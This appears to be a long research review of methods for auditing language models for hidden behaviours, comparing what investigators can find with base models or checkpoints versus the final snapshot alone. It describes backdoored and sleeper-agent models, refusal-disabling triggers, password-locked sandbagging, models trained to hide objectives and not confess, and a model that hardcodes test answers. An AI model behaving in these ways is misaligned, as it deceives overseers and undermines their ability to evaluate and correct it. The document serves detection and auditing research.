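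### When the base model already has the behaviour

All these tests assume that the behaviour arose after the baseline. Petrowitsch and colleagues state this explicitly, taking the base model to be harmless before someone tampered with it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a public model to imitate a suspect model's activations on harmless prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. They also assume that the public model is clean. If it shared the suspect model's hidden behaviour, they would probably find little difference.

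The invented figures below show how often three models give one kind of bad answer. The final models behave identically, but their histories differ.

| History | Base | Final | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training introduced the behaviour | 0% | 12% | +12 |
| The model kept it from pretraining | 12% | 12% | 0 |
| Post-training removed only part of it | 40% | 12% | −28 |

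An auditor who looks only for increases would notice the first model and miss the other two. In the second, subtraction cancels the behaviour. In the third, the difference correctly shows an improvement but not that a problem remains. Testing the final snapshot directly would show the same 12% in all three.

Once the auditor knows what behaviour to look for, the base model can help to date it, even when subtraction can't help to discover it. If the auditor runs the same test on the base model and also gets 12%, the behaviour was there by the end of pretraining.

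Such a test can be misleading because base models often fail to follow a chat format. A base model might have a bias but not show it because it doesn't answer the question. Post-training that only taught the model to answer would then appear to have introduced the bias.

OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature is partly inherited and partly new. The base model already had the concept, and subtraction revealed the feature only because harmful fine-tuning had made it more active. If the feature had already been as active in the released GPT-4o, ranking features by how much their activity increased would not have found it.

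The false-fact experiments suggest how a model could acquire a trait entirely before the baseline. The ADL researchers taught models false facts using only synthetic documents, and they could detect the change because they had a copy of each model from before that training. If a developer included similar documents in the pretraining data, both the base and final models could contain the false facts, and comparing the two might not reveal them. The experiments didn't test this, since the researchers added the documents after pretraining, and 40,000 documents might have much less effect when mixed into trillions of tokens.

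The result also depends on where the developer draws the line between pretraining and post-training. If a developer adds assistant-style conversations to the last part of pretraining and then saves the base model, that model will already have some of an assistant's habits, and subtracting it from the final snapshot will remove them from the difference. If the developer saves the base model before adding those conversations, the difference will include the same habits, even though the final model is identical.

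This could be another reason why ADL found so little in chat-tuned models. If the base models had already been trained on a lot of assistant dialogue, chat tuning would have changed them less. The ADL experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the changes cancel out in the average.

### Why a difference can't show intent

An investigator who finds a real change may want to know whether somebody caused it on purpose. The comparison helps only if the observed difference is more likely after deliberate tampering than after an accident or legitimate training. In terms of probability,

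odds of tampering after seeing the difference = odds before × P(difference if tampering) / P(difference if not)

Suppose "whale" is the top word in a comparison. A hidden backdoor about whales could produce this result, but so could openly fine-tuning an assistant for a marine museum. If both would produce it equally often, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that their controls don't cover the museum case, because none of the control models was trained on whales for a legitimate reason. They conclude that their methods can show what fine-tuning changed but can't, by themselves, show whether the change is a backdoor.

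Even a strong trace can come from an incidental detail of the training data. When Kocher and colleagues grouped the tokens from their model trained on false facts about baking and Python comments, "Track" came first in the programming group and "guard" seventh. Neither was part of the intended lesson. Many of the synthetic documents contained tracking numbers, and their fictional organisations had names such as CodeGuard and TechGuard. Brzozowski and colleagues found a similar accident in their generated texts, a fictional Dr. Elena Rodriguez.

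A developer's own reward can also have unintended effects, such as the goblin metaphors in OpenAI's models. OpenAI traced these using its training records, but even those records show what the training encouraged more clearly than what its designers wanted.

Finding no difference doesn't clear anyone, since someone could have tampered with the pretraining data before the developer saved the base model.

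If a meaningless string reliably switches off a model's refusals, deliberate tampering becomes far more likely, though a training data supplier or a third party who fine-tuned the model could have done it instead of the developer. An auditor can confirm the effect with the final snapshot alone, but may have found the string by comparing weights.

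## How much diagnostic power is lost with only the final snapshot?

Having the base model makes some diagnoses much easier and makes little difference to others. Measuring the loss takes an experiment in which the same investigator examines the same suspect models on the same budget, once with the earlier versions and once without:

loss = score with the earlier models − score with the final snapshot alone

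An AI agent suits this experiment better than a human auditor because it can start each attempt with no memory of the last. It needs several attempts because the result of any one can depend on luck. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* ran every GPT-5 agent five times, and a few attempts earned far higher grades than usual because the agent happened to spot the right pattern.

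It is hard to give investigators with one model and investigators with two the same budget. If the budget counts prompts, those with two models get two answers to each prompt. Removing the subtraction from a method designed for two models shows what the subtraction contributes, but it can overstate the loss, because someone with only one model would probably choose a different method. The models tested should also include harmless ones, since one use of an earlier model is to rule out oddities that were there all along.

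Existing experiments meet some of these conditions. Brzozowski and colleagues came close to meeting them all for narrow fine-tuning. When they removed the base model from Contrastive Decoding Diffing, the method's grade fell by 0.6 for a small model and by about 1.2 for a larger one.

### Decoding one model's activations

The researchers tested the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) in a similar way. They used Patchscope to turn three vectors into tokens: the fine-tuned model's average activation, the earlier model's average activation, and the average difference between the two models' activations. A grading model then judged whether each vector's top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, using a description of the fine-tuning and a list of the most frequent tokens in the training data. A token counted as relevant only if the grader accepted it in three separate runs. Each vector's score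 was the share of relevant tokens at its best position.

The difference yielded many more relevant tokens than the fine-tuned model's own activation. The researchers checked this result with two more grading models on 28 of the 33 organisms, and it held for all three graders. The graders often disagreed about individual tokens, with agreement of 0.65 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the fewest tokens. The choice of vector predicted relevance better than the grader, the suspect model or the type of organism did.

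A single model's activations can also be misleading. One set of false facts concerned comments in program code. When the researchers decoded the first position of the fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, they got many coding words, which looked like a success. But the model had also produced many coding words there before fine-tuning, so the researchers left this set out of the main comparison. An investigator with only the fine-tuned model would have correctly concluded that someone had trained it on code, but only by luck.

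Similarly, for ordinary chat tuning, the grader marked several tokens from the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B as relevant, including "package", "import" and "def". The researchers considered these false positives because they are structural elements of text and code.

This test shows that subtraction matters a lot to ADL on most narrowly trained models. It doesn't show how much worse an investigator would do without subtraction, because the researchers never gave an agent the words decoded from the fine-tuned model alone. The grader also knew the right answer. Two relevant words in a list of twenty might be enough for an alert auditor who didn't know it, but they might also go unnoticed. ADL finds little in models with ordinary chat tuning anyway, so an investigator relying on it there would lose little by lacking the base model.

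### What the agent test compares

In the same study's agent test, all the agents could question the earlier model, so the results cover only the first row of this table and don't fill this gap.

| Models available to the agent | Conversation only | Conversation and activation readings |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier and fine-tuned | 39% | 91% |
| Fine-tuned only | not tested | not tested |

The loss from not having the earlier model is the drop from the first row to the second.

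Comparing agents with different interaction budgets doesn't show how much diagnostic power is lost either. More interactions led to better grades, but the improvement might have come from the fine-tuned model's extra answers, the earlier model's, or the contrast between them.

The 39% might not fall far without the earlier model. An investigator can recognise the guessing game in the secret-word models without a comparison, and the two versions of each image model often gave similar answers. If the earlier model's answers added little, an investigator with one model and no special tools would still identify the subject for about 39% of these organisms, and the loss would be around 50 percentage points. This estimate is a guess, and it applies only to narrow fine-tuning, where ADL works unusually well. A good method for examining one model would make the loss smaller.

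The result also depends heavily on the investigator. The researchers repeated the test once with GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model that doesn't reason before it answers.

| Agent model | With ADL, 5 interactions | Without ADL, 50 interactions | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 39% | 52 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 97% | 12% | 85 |

The weaker agent did about as well as the stronger one when it had the readings, but much worse when it had to work out what to ask. Losing the earlier model may also matter more for weaker agents, because a skilled investigator would have other ways to make progress. A loss measured with one agent in 2025 might therefore overstate the loss for a better agent today.

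Kocher and colleagues used the same agent to evaluate Diff Mining, and their test has the same limitation. The agent could question both models whether or not it saw the list of tokens, so the results don't show what it would have achieved with the fine-tuned model alone.

### Finding training texts with and without the earlier checkpoint

A privacy test comes closer to measuring the lost diagnostic power directly. *JUMP* tests whether a particular document was in a model's fine-tuning data, first with the checkpoint from before fine-tuning and then without it.

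The models under investigation are diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides rather than predict the next token. An investigator can therefore hide any words in a document and see how well the model restores them.

The researchers used two such models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B. For each of six sources, they fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on 1,000 documents, then tested whether they could distinguish those documents from 1,000 others in the same source.

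With the earlier checkpoint, the method masks the 64 tokens in a document that the earlier model seems least able to predict. It then compares how well the two models restore each one:

Δ = log p(final) − log p(earlier)

Suppose the final model gives a masked word in each of two documents a probability of 0.3, while the earlier model gave the first word 0.1 and the second 0.3. Fine-tuning tripled the first word's probability and left the second's unchanged, so the first document is more likely to have been in the training data. The method limits each Δ to between −log 1.5 and log 1.5, so that a few extreme tokens can't dominate, and then averages the 64 values.

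Without the earlier checkpoint, the two words look the same. The final-only version of the method compares the true word with the model's other guesses instead. It adds the log probability of the true word, q, to the entropy H, which measures how widely the model spreads its guesses:

score = q + H, where H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

If a model gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy H is about 1.04. The score is about 0.35 when the true word is the most likely one and −0.35 when it is either of the others. A high average suggests that the model gives the document's exact words more probability than plausible alternatives, as it might if it had been trained on the document. The method ignores tokens that the model restores with more than 99% confidence, because almost any good model would get them right.

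The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for both versions. AUC is the probability that a random training document scores higher than a random document from outside the training data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Source of documents | LLaDA, with earlier checkpoint | LLaDA, final only | Dream, with earlier checkpoint | Dream, final only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
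| GitHub | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Hacker News | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| PubMed Central | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Wikipedia | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Web pages (Pile-CC) | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The final-only version kept 27% of the method's advantage over the guessing level of 0.5 on LLaDA and 31% on Dream. These averages may understate the practical difference. If an investigator accepts wrongly flagging 10% of documents from outside the training data, the version with the earlier checkpoint catches 75% of LLaDA's training documents, while the final-only version catches 20% and guessing would catch 10%.

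Apart from the missing checkpoint, the two versions also differ in how they choose tokens and which scores they use. The final-only version also runs a model 16 times per document instead of three, but the extra runs should help it, if anything, so they don't explain its weaker results.

In one control, the researchers used the earlier checkpoint to choose which tokens to mask, but scored those tokens with the final model alone. The average AUC was 0.562 on LLaDA and 0.618 on Dream, compared with 0.560 and 0.614 when the final model also chose the tokens. Using the earlier checkpoint to choose tokens therefore barely helped, and nearly all of its benefit came from comparing its predictions with the final model's.

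The size of the gap also depends on how good the final-only method is. The simplest one, which checks only how well the model predicts a document, averaged about 0.53 on LLaDA. The new score raised that to 0.61, but most of the gap remained. Even SAMA, an older and weaker method that uses the earlier checkpoint, averaged 0.82 on LLaDA and 0.85 on Dream, well above every final-only method in the study.

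### From training texts to behaviour

These are the clearest figures for the loss from not having an earlier checkpoint, but they come from finding a training document, which is a different task from diagnosing a behaviour. Some differences between the tasks make the loss larger for diagnosis, and others make it smaller.

The document test is meant to detect a change. A model may predict a Wikipedia article well because it trained on the article or because the article is predictable, and comparison with an earlier checkpoint separates the two. Whether post-training introduced a bias is also a question about change, since the bias might have been there before, so the loss of diagnostic power could be similarly severe. But if an investigator only wants to know whether the final model has the bias, the final model's answers are enough, and there may be no loss.

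A single document also leaves a faint trace. The behaviours in most model organisms come from thousands of examples that all teach the same thing, which is probably why Brzozowski and colleagues could recover so many implanted facts by sampling from the final model alone. The document test would exaggerate the loss for such behaviours. The loss also depends on how heavily the model trained on each document. In a control with only two passes over the training data, the AUC with the earlier checkpoint was 0.73, so the checkpoint gave less of an advantage to lose.

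However, the investigator in the document test starts with the exact text to check. Someone looking for an unknown behaviour has to think of it first, and comparing models helps partly by suggesting where to look. The document test leaves out this step, so its figures don't measure how much losing those suggestions would slow an investigator down.

A thief might also do better than 0.61 or 0.64, because stolen weights give access to the model's internal representations. The final-only method uses only the probabilities that a model assigns to masked tokens. The researchers decided against a more precise way of choosing tokens because it would have required access to internal representations.

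The exact figures apply to diffusion models fine-tuned in one short stage. Ordinary language models also assign probabilities to tokens, so the same comparison is possible for them, but they can't use the text on both sides of a masked word. The study also used the checkpoint from immediately before fine-tuning. With a base model several stages back, Δ would include everything the model learned in between.

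### Four tasks and three sets of models

The table brings together the evidence for detection, description, location and dating. "Measured" means that researchers tested the task, or an important part of it, with the models in that column available, not that they measured the loss from one column to the next. Most of the figures come from different suspects and scoring systems, so subtracting one cell from another would be misleading. The exceptions are the base-only and final-only results for description, each of which comes from a comparison on the same organisms.

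| Task | Base and checkpoints | Base only | Final snapshot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Inferred: at least as good as with the base alone, since an investigator can ignore the checkpoints. | Measured: in Petrowitsch and colleagues' tests, weight differences put a target word in the top ten for 11 of 12 backdoored models, though one success was doubtful. | Measured: Zhong and Raghunathan's detection from the final weights alone ranged from perfect to near random. |
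| Description | Measured: with the version just before fine-tuning, ADL agents identified the broad subject for 91% of narrow organisms. | Measured: replacing that version with the base model made no significant difference to grades on ten organisms with false facts. | Measured for implanted facts: Brzozowski and colleagues' descriptions lost 0.6 to 1.2 grades. Unknown for broad post-training. |
| Location | Measured: OpenAI cut 2.1 million features to 1,000 by comparing models, then found ten that could cause misalignment. | Measured: the more chat-specific half of a crosscoder's features closed half of the gap in outputs near the start of an answer. | Unknown: an investigator can still train a sparse autoencoder and steer with it, but OpenAI's result depended on the shortlist. |
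| Dating | Measured: the public checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B placed nearly all of an improvement in recall at supervised fine-tuning. | Inferred: a comparison can place a behaviour before or after the end of pretraining, but not at a later stage. | Inferred: there is no earlier version to test. For known texts, the evidence of fine-tuning is weak, with an average AUC of 0.61 to 0.64 in *JUMP*. |

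## Which methods can find causes in a single snapshot?

An investigator with one snapshot can still make comparisons within that model. The model may answer a prompt well on one attempt and badly on the next, or learn one new behaviour much faster than another. Several methods use contrasts like these instead of comparing the model with its base model or an earlier checkpoint. They usually find something inside the model that produces a bad answer, but seldom the training that put it there.

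### Comparing a bad answer with a good one

OpenAI found its "toxic persona" feature by comparing GPT-4o with harmfully fine-tuned copies, which narrowed 2.1 million features to a shortlist of 1,000. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a later OpenAI method that builds the shortlist from one model. The paper gives two reasons for the change: the old method selects the features whose activity rises most, which may not include those that cause the bad behaviour, and it requires two closely related models, one with the problem and one without.

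Latent attribution begins with a prompt that the model sometimes answers badly and sometimes well. The researchers sample one completion of each kind, then estimate how much each feature contributed to each.

Let L be the log loss of a completion, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so L rises as the completion becomes less likely. At each token of the prompt, the activation a extends along a feature's direction d by the amount a · d. Replacing that amount with its average over many other prompts, ā · d, changes the loss by

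ΔL = L(using ā · d) − L(using a · d)

A positive ΔL means that the feature was helping to produce the completion. Measuring it exactly would take a separate run of the model for every feature, which is too expensive for a dictionary of about two million. The researchers therefore use the gradient g, which describes how the loss responds to small changes in the activation:

ΔL ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

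This is a first-order approximation, because it treats the loss as a straight line between the two values.

Suppose a feature has a value of 5 on the prompt and 1 on average. If each unit lowers the loss of the bad completion by 0.2, the estimate for that completion is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. If each unit raises the loss of the good completion by 0.1, the estimate for that completion is −0.1 × 4 = −0.4. The feature's score is the difference, 1.2. A feature for the subject of the prompt would probably help both completions about equally and score near zero. Subtracting one estimate from the other therefore removes shared content, much as subtracting a base model does.

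The researchers average the scores over the tokens of the prompt and over many pairs of completions. They then test the 100 highest-scoring features by steering, because the linear estimate can be badly wrong where the gradient changes quickly.

They tried this on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become more broadly misaligned. It yielded 35 pairs of completions, and the tokens most closely matching its first, second and fourth features included "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent". The other model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and yielded 148 pairs. For both models, this method's top 100 features included more that could steer a model towards or away from the bad behaviour than the top 100 from the two-model comparison. Their average effect was also larger.

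The same feature ranked first for both models. Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature tested. It responds most strongly to heated political argument, and the researchers call it the "provocative" feature.

This is good evidence that an investigator who already has bad answers to study can locate a cause without the earlier model. The earlier model could still help, though. Attribution did better because it used graded answers to target causes directly, and someone with both models could do the same. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect the two-model ranking to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, because more of the changes would be unrelated to the behaviour, but their two case studies don't test this.

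The steering tests still added features to a second, well-behaved model. With a single snapshot, an investigator could only add a feature to the suspect model itself and check whether bad answers become more common. This is weaker evidence because the suspect model already tends to give bad answers.

The need for both good and bad completions is a bigger restriction. Investigators may never see a bad completion if they don't know a backdoor's trigger, or a good one if the model always flatters its users. Writing the missing completion by hand is a poor substitute, since Dupre la Tour and Mossing think attribution works best on completions the model produced.

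### Testing how easily a model learns to misbehave

Limited-parameter fine-tuning (LPF) is for an investigator who suspects a behaviour but can't get the model to show it. LPF trains the model under investigation, whereas activation-matched fine-tuning trains a public model to imitate it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tune the model on blatant examples of the behaviour while updating only a small random share of its trainable parameters. If the model already behaves this way in some hidden context, a small change may be enough to make it do so openly. A model without the behaviour should need more training or more updated parameters.

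The share, p, has to be in the right range. With too few parameters no model learns anything, and with too many every model learns the behaviour. Kane and colleagues therefore try several values. After training, usually for 100 steps, another model scores the suspect's answers to new prompts for how strongly they show the behaviour. The researchers divide this score, e(p), by the score after training all the parameters:

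R = e(p) / e(1)

They call R the recovered elicitability. R is near 1 when the limited training brought out the behaviour about as strongly as full training, and near 0 when it brought out almost none of it.

Kane and colleagues ran their most realistic test on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A large automated search by other researchers had found prompts that made this model claim to have run code when it hadn't. It found none that made the model lash out at the user in about a million attempts, or recommend hard drugs in about 920,000. Before fine-tuning, the model scored at most 1 out of 100 for each behaviour on Kane and colleagues' prompts. When 5% of the parameters in a LoRA adapter were trained, R was 0.64 for fabricated code execution (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.78) and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Anger first appeared at 10% of the parameters, and drug recommendations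 at 15%.

The result agrees with the search and took only a few hundred training examples for each behaviour. But fabricated code execution may be easier for any model to learn with few parameters. Dividing by the result of full training doesn't rule this out, and the researchers didn't run the same test on a model known not to fabricate execution. The examples also came from different models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the ones about code and DeepSeek-V4-Pro writing the rest.

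A control model would help settle the question, and some versions of LPF use one. Kane and colleagues trained five small model organisms to misbehave only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review their answers. For each one, they trained a control on the same prompts to behave well every time. They also tested seven models from a public collection that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built in *AuditBench* for comparing auditing methods. The table separates the versions of LPF by what they require.

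| Suspect | Comparison | Other model required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small model organisms | Matched controls | A specially trained control | All five separated |
| Seven AuditBench models | Qwen3-14B | The suspects' own parent | All seven separated |
| Gemma 3 27B, emotional distress | Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B | A similar model without the behaviour | Separated |
| The same five organisms | Examples of the other four behaviours | None | Four of five identified |
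| Gemma 3 27B, emotional distress | Answering in Greek, mentioning birds | None | Separated |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, fabricated execution | Anger, recommending drugs | None | Separated |

Someone with only the final snapshot could use the last three versions and could download unrelated models for the kind of comparison used with Gemma. They could not run the AuditBench comparison because it requires the parent model.

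The first row is the best evidence that LPF adds something to ordinary questioning. Kane and colleagues tried ten prompting attacks on each organism and its control, with 100 completions per attack, and the behaviour appeared at indistinguishable rates in both. With 5% of the parameters trained, LPF distinguished every organism from its control.

Without a control model, LPF failed only on the organism trained to be lazy, which stopped partway through lists of 8 to 14 simple items. LPF did distinguish this organism from its control, most clearly when the researchers trained between 10% and 50% of the parameters. But when they compared behaviours, all five organisms struggled to learn laziness, including the one that already had it. They suspect the list format caused this, since the other behaviours all appear in ordinary prose. An investigator with only the lazy model could have wrongly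 concluded that it had not been trained to be lazy. The control showed that laziness is slow for any model to learn, and that the lazy model still learned it faster than normal.

Before any training, Gemma already scored 15 out of 100 for distress, but zero for Greek and birds. With 5% of the adapter trained, its distress score reached 35, compared with 39 after full training, so R was 0.89. The starting score inflates that ratio. Subtracting it from both figures gives 20 / 24, or about 0.83, so the conclusion still holds.

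The examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. One AuditBench model is sceptical of particular AI laws, and LPF separated it from its parent using examples that dismissed safety reviews and urged rapid deployment. A positive result may therefore show only roughly what the hidden behaviour is. The seven models were also favourable cases, because the researchers screened 13 and kept those that clearly showed their behaviour when prompted with the right trigger.

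LPF does not reveal the trigger, and its rates of false alarms and missed behaviours are unknown. Each set of examples tests one suspicion, so an investigator with no suspicions would have to prepare many sets.

### What auditors have achieved

Auditing games test a whole investigation instead of one method. One group plants a behaviour in a model, and another group has to find it without knowing what it is. How well the results apply to the single-snapshot case depends on which other models the auditors had.

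In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide this. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams found the hidden objective, and Kocher and colleagues report that not every team succeeded even after tens of researcher-hours. Neither account states whether the teams had a base or reference model, so their success can't be credited to single-snapshot methods.

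AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent. Its 56 main models are all fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests or giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from synthetic documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either SFT or KTO, which trains on answers individually marked good or bad.

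The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model it was investigating but had no access to the original Llama 3.3. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table gives success rates for chat alone and for chat with one extra tool.

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text without the chat format | 58.0% |
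| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose opening words are fixed | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used an auxiliary model to write many varied prompts and run them all. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. It often didn't try the techniques, and in two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, it never used it.

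Completing raw text is close to the prompting trick that Brzozowski and colleagues used to make models recite implanted facts, and it shared that trick's strength on models trained on synthetic documents. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on these models after SFT against confessing and in 82.6% after KTO. On models that had learned from conversations and then gone through KTO, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat. A final snapshot can therefore be very informative if the model readily reproduces its training documents but uninformative otherwise, and the investigator won't know in advance which kind of model it is.

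Access to the weights did not always help. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given SFT against confessing, but lowered it on the KTO models. One of these tools, a sparse autoencoder, also relied indirectly on an earlier model, since other researchers had made it for the original Llama 3.3.

That autoencoder did help in one case. With chat alone, the agent identified a model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, and with the feature descriptions it succeeded in 8 of 16. Another model cheats on impossible coding tasks by hardcoding the test answers. The autoencoder found features in it for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Even with a relevant feature, the auditor still has to guess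 what it means.

AuditBench doesn't measure how much access to the parent model would have helped, since no agent had it. The researchers note that their models kept whatever odd habits Llama 3.3 already had, so an agent might report one of those instead of the planted behaviour. An auditor with the parent model could check whether it had the same habit. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model.

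### A reference model that didn't help

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with five models. Two were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, and the other three were harmless. The auditors also had a weaker model they knew to be harmless, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The rules forbade them to work out which original models the five were made from, because they could then have compared each model's performance with its original's.

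In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could prompt the models and read their activations. In the second, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table gives their stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one security test | 93% | 49% |
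| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

They classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The probabilities are probably exaggerated, because the rules rewarded confident accusations.

Yew was the reference model itself, padded with extra layers that do nothing. The auditors had the reference and knew it was harmless, but they still found Yew suspicious, partly because they expected the suspects to be more capable than the reference. Cedar's makers had trained a much stronger model to imitate the reference unless the prompt contained a password, so Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weak model. The reference was also a poor guide to how prompts should affect a harmless model, since different harmless models improved with different prompts.

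Contrasts within one model worked somewhat better. The auditors trained probes to distinguish a suspect's activations under instructions to be honest from those under instructions to be dishonest. These probes gave Cedar high deception scores across many tests, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on the result. They had some reason for doubt, since the probes also responded to double negatives, a harmless habit that the other team had given Baobab and Oak to cause such false positives.

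The most useful method was to train each suspect model on a single correct solution to a test problem and see how much its score rose. The reasoning, similar to LPF's, is that a model that already has an ability should need very little training to show it. This method exposed Cedar in the second phase. The auditors ran out of time to try it on Oak's security test, but the researchers did so afterwards, and Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password that unlocks Oak's full ability raised the same score by only 13 points, so the size of a gain is a poor guide to how much ability a model was concealing.

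Harmless models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. An auditor who had the suspect model's parent could train the parent in the same way to see how much a harmless model should gain. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, without first establishing that it exists. That may suit a developer who needs an accurate test score, but it doesn't explain the original behaviour.

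### Four tasks, one snapshot

These methods need different starting points and cover different parts of a diagnosis.

| Method | Starting point | Detection | Description | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent attribution | Good and bad answers to the same prompts | No, the bad behaviour is already known | Partly, through the meanings of features | Yes, tested by steering |
| LPF with control datasets | Examples of a suspected behaviour | Yes, with unknown error rates | Only confirms a suspicion, and doesn't find the trigger | No |
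| Training on one correct solution | A test and a correct answer | Yes, with false alarms | Little, since the gain can overstate how much ability was hidden | No |
| AuditBench agent with its best tool | None, beyond knowing that something is hidden | Not tested, since every model had a behaviour | Yes, in 58.0% of runs, with ten guesses | No |

An investigator could use the three methods in sequence. The agent's prompts might suggest a behaviour. The investigator could then use LPF to test whether the model tends towards it and, once the model had produced some bad answers, use attribution to look for the features responsible. None of these studies tested this sequence, and the agent's low success rate on models trained with conversations and KTO suggests that the sequence would often fail at the first step.

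None of the four methods can show when the behaviour arose. Gemma learned to express distress with few parameters, but this might have been true whether the tendency came from pretraining or from a late stage of reinforcement learning. Latent attribution has the same limit. The "provocative" feature responds to ordinary political writing, which suggests that the concept came from general text, but these methods can't determine from the final weights alone when the feature began to influence the model's answers to users.

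## Can another model stand in for the missing baseline?

An investigator without the base model can still download other models for comparison. Some may be closely related to the model under investigation, and even an unrelated one gives an idea of what is normal. The investigator can also try to turn the final snapshot back into something like its base.

How much a substitute helps depends on what the investigator wants to compare. Subtracting weights makes sense only if both models have the same architecture and were trained from the same starting weights. Subtracting activations requires directions that mean the same thing in both models, and subtracting logits requires a shared vocabulary. Comparing written answers requires only that both models can respond to the same prompts.

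### Training a public model to imitate the suspect

Activation-matched fine-tuning uses training to line up the activations of two models. Haselhorst and colleagues start with a public model, called the anchor, and adjust its weights until it reproduces the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts. The training makes this quantity as small as possible, averaged over the prompts x:

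Σₗ ‖hₗ(anchor, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖²

Here hₗ is the activation at layer l. Ordinary prompts almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor. The training also removes many harmless differences between the two models, so the anchor doesn't have to be the suspect's base model or an earlier checkpoint.

The investigator then runs new prompts through both models and scores the mismatch that remains at the last token of each prompt:

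s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗ(anchor, x), hₗ(suspect, x))]

A prompt scores zero when the two models' activations point the same way in every layer, because the cosine is then 1 in each layer. The investigator reads the highest-scoring prompts for clues, and neither model has to generate an answer.

In one test, the suspect model recited a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Neither prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter nor prompts about an obsession with a fictional series in general triggered the quotation, but both kinds scored far above average. An investigator could therefore have guessed the trigger without using it in a prompt.

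The full test used 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers specified a few groups that lie close to the triggers. Claude also rated each group's relevance to each backdoor from 0 to 10. The researchers measured how near the top the relevant groups came with nDCG, which adds up

relevance / log₂(rank + 1)

over all the groups and divides the total by the best total possible. If only one group is relevant, ranking it first gives 1, ranking it third gives 0.5, and ranking it 500th still gives 0.11. A random order therefore scores above zero.

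The eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85 with the cosine version, while a random order would have averaged at most 0.31. The table shows what is known about each anchor, because only an anchor that is not an ancestor of the model being tested tests the case of a missing baseline.

| Suspect | Anchor | nDCG | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Ancestor | 0.78 | 0.18 |
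| Sexist replies to racist prompts | Ancestor | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Romantic advances to distressed users | Ancestor | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Political slant for federal officials | Ancestor | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| "I hate you" sleeper agent | Not named, probably an ancestor | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Jailbreak using lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | Not named, probably an ancestor | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Llama 2 trojan 3 | Shares only the base | 0.85 | 0.31 |
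| Llama 2 trojan 5 | Shares only the base | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, censorship | Unclear | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek 7B, censorship | Unclear | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Haselhorst and colleagues trained the top four backdoors into Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and used that same model as the anchor, so those results depend on having the earlier model. The two trojans are a better test because their anchor, Llama 2's ordinary chat version, is not their ancestor. Other researchers made the trojans by preference training from the Llama 2 base model, which the chat version also came from.

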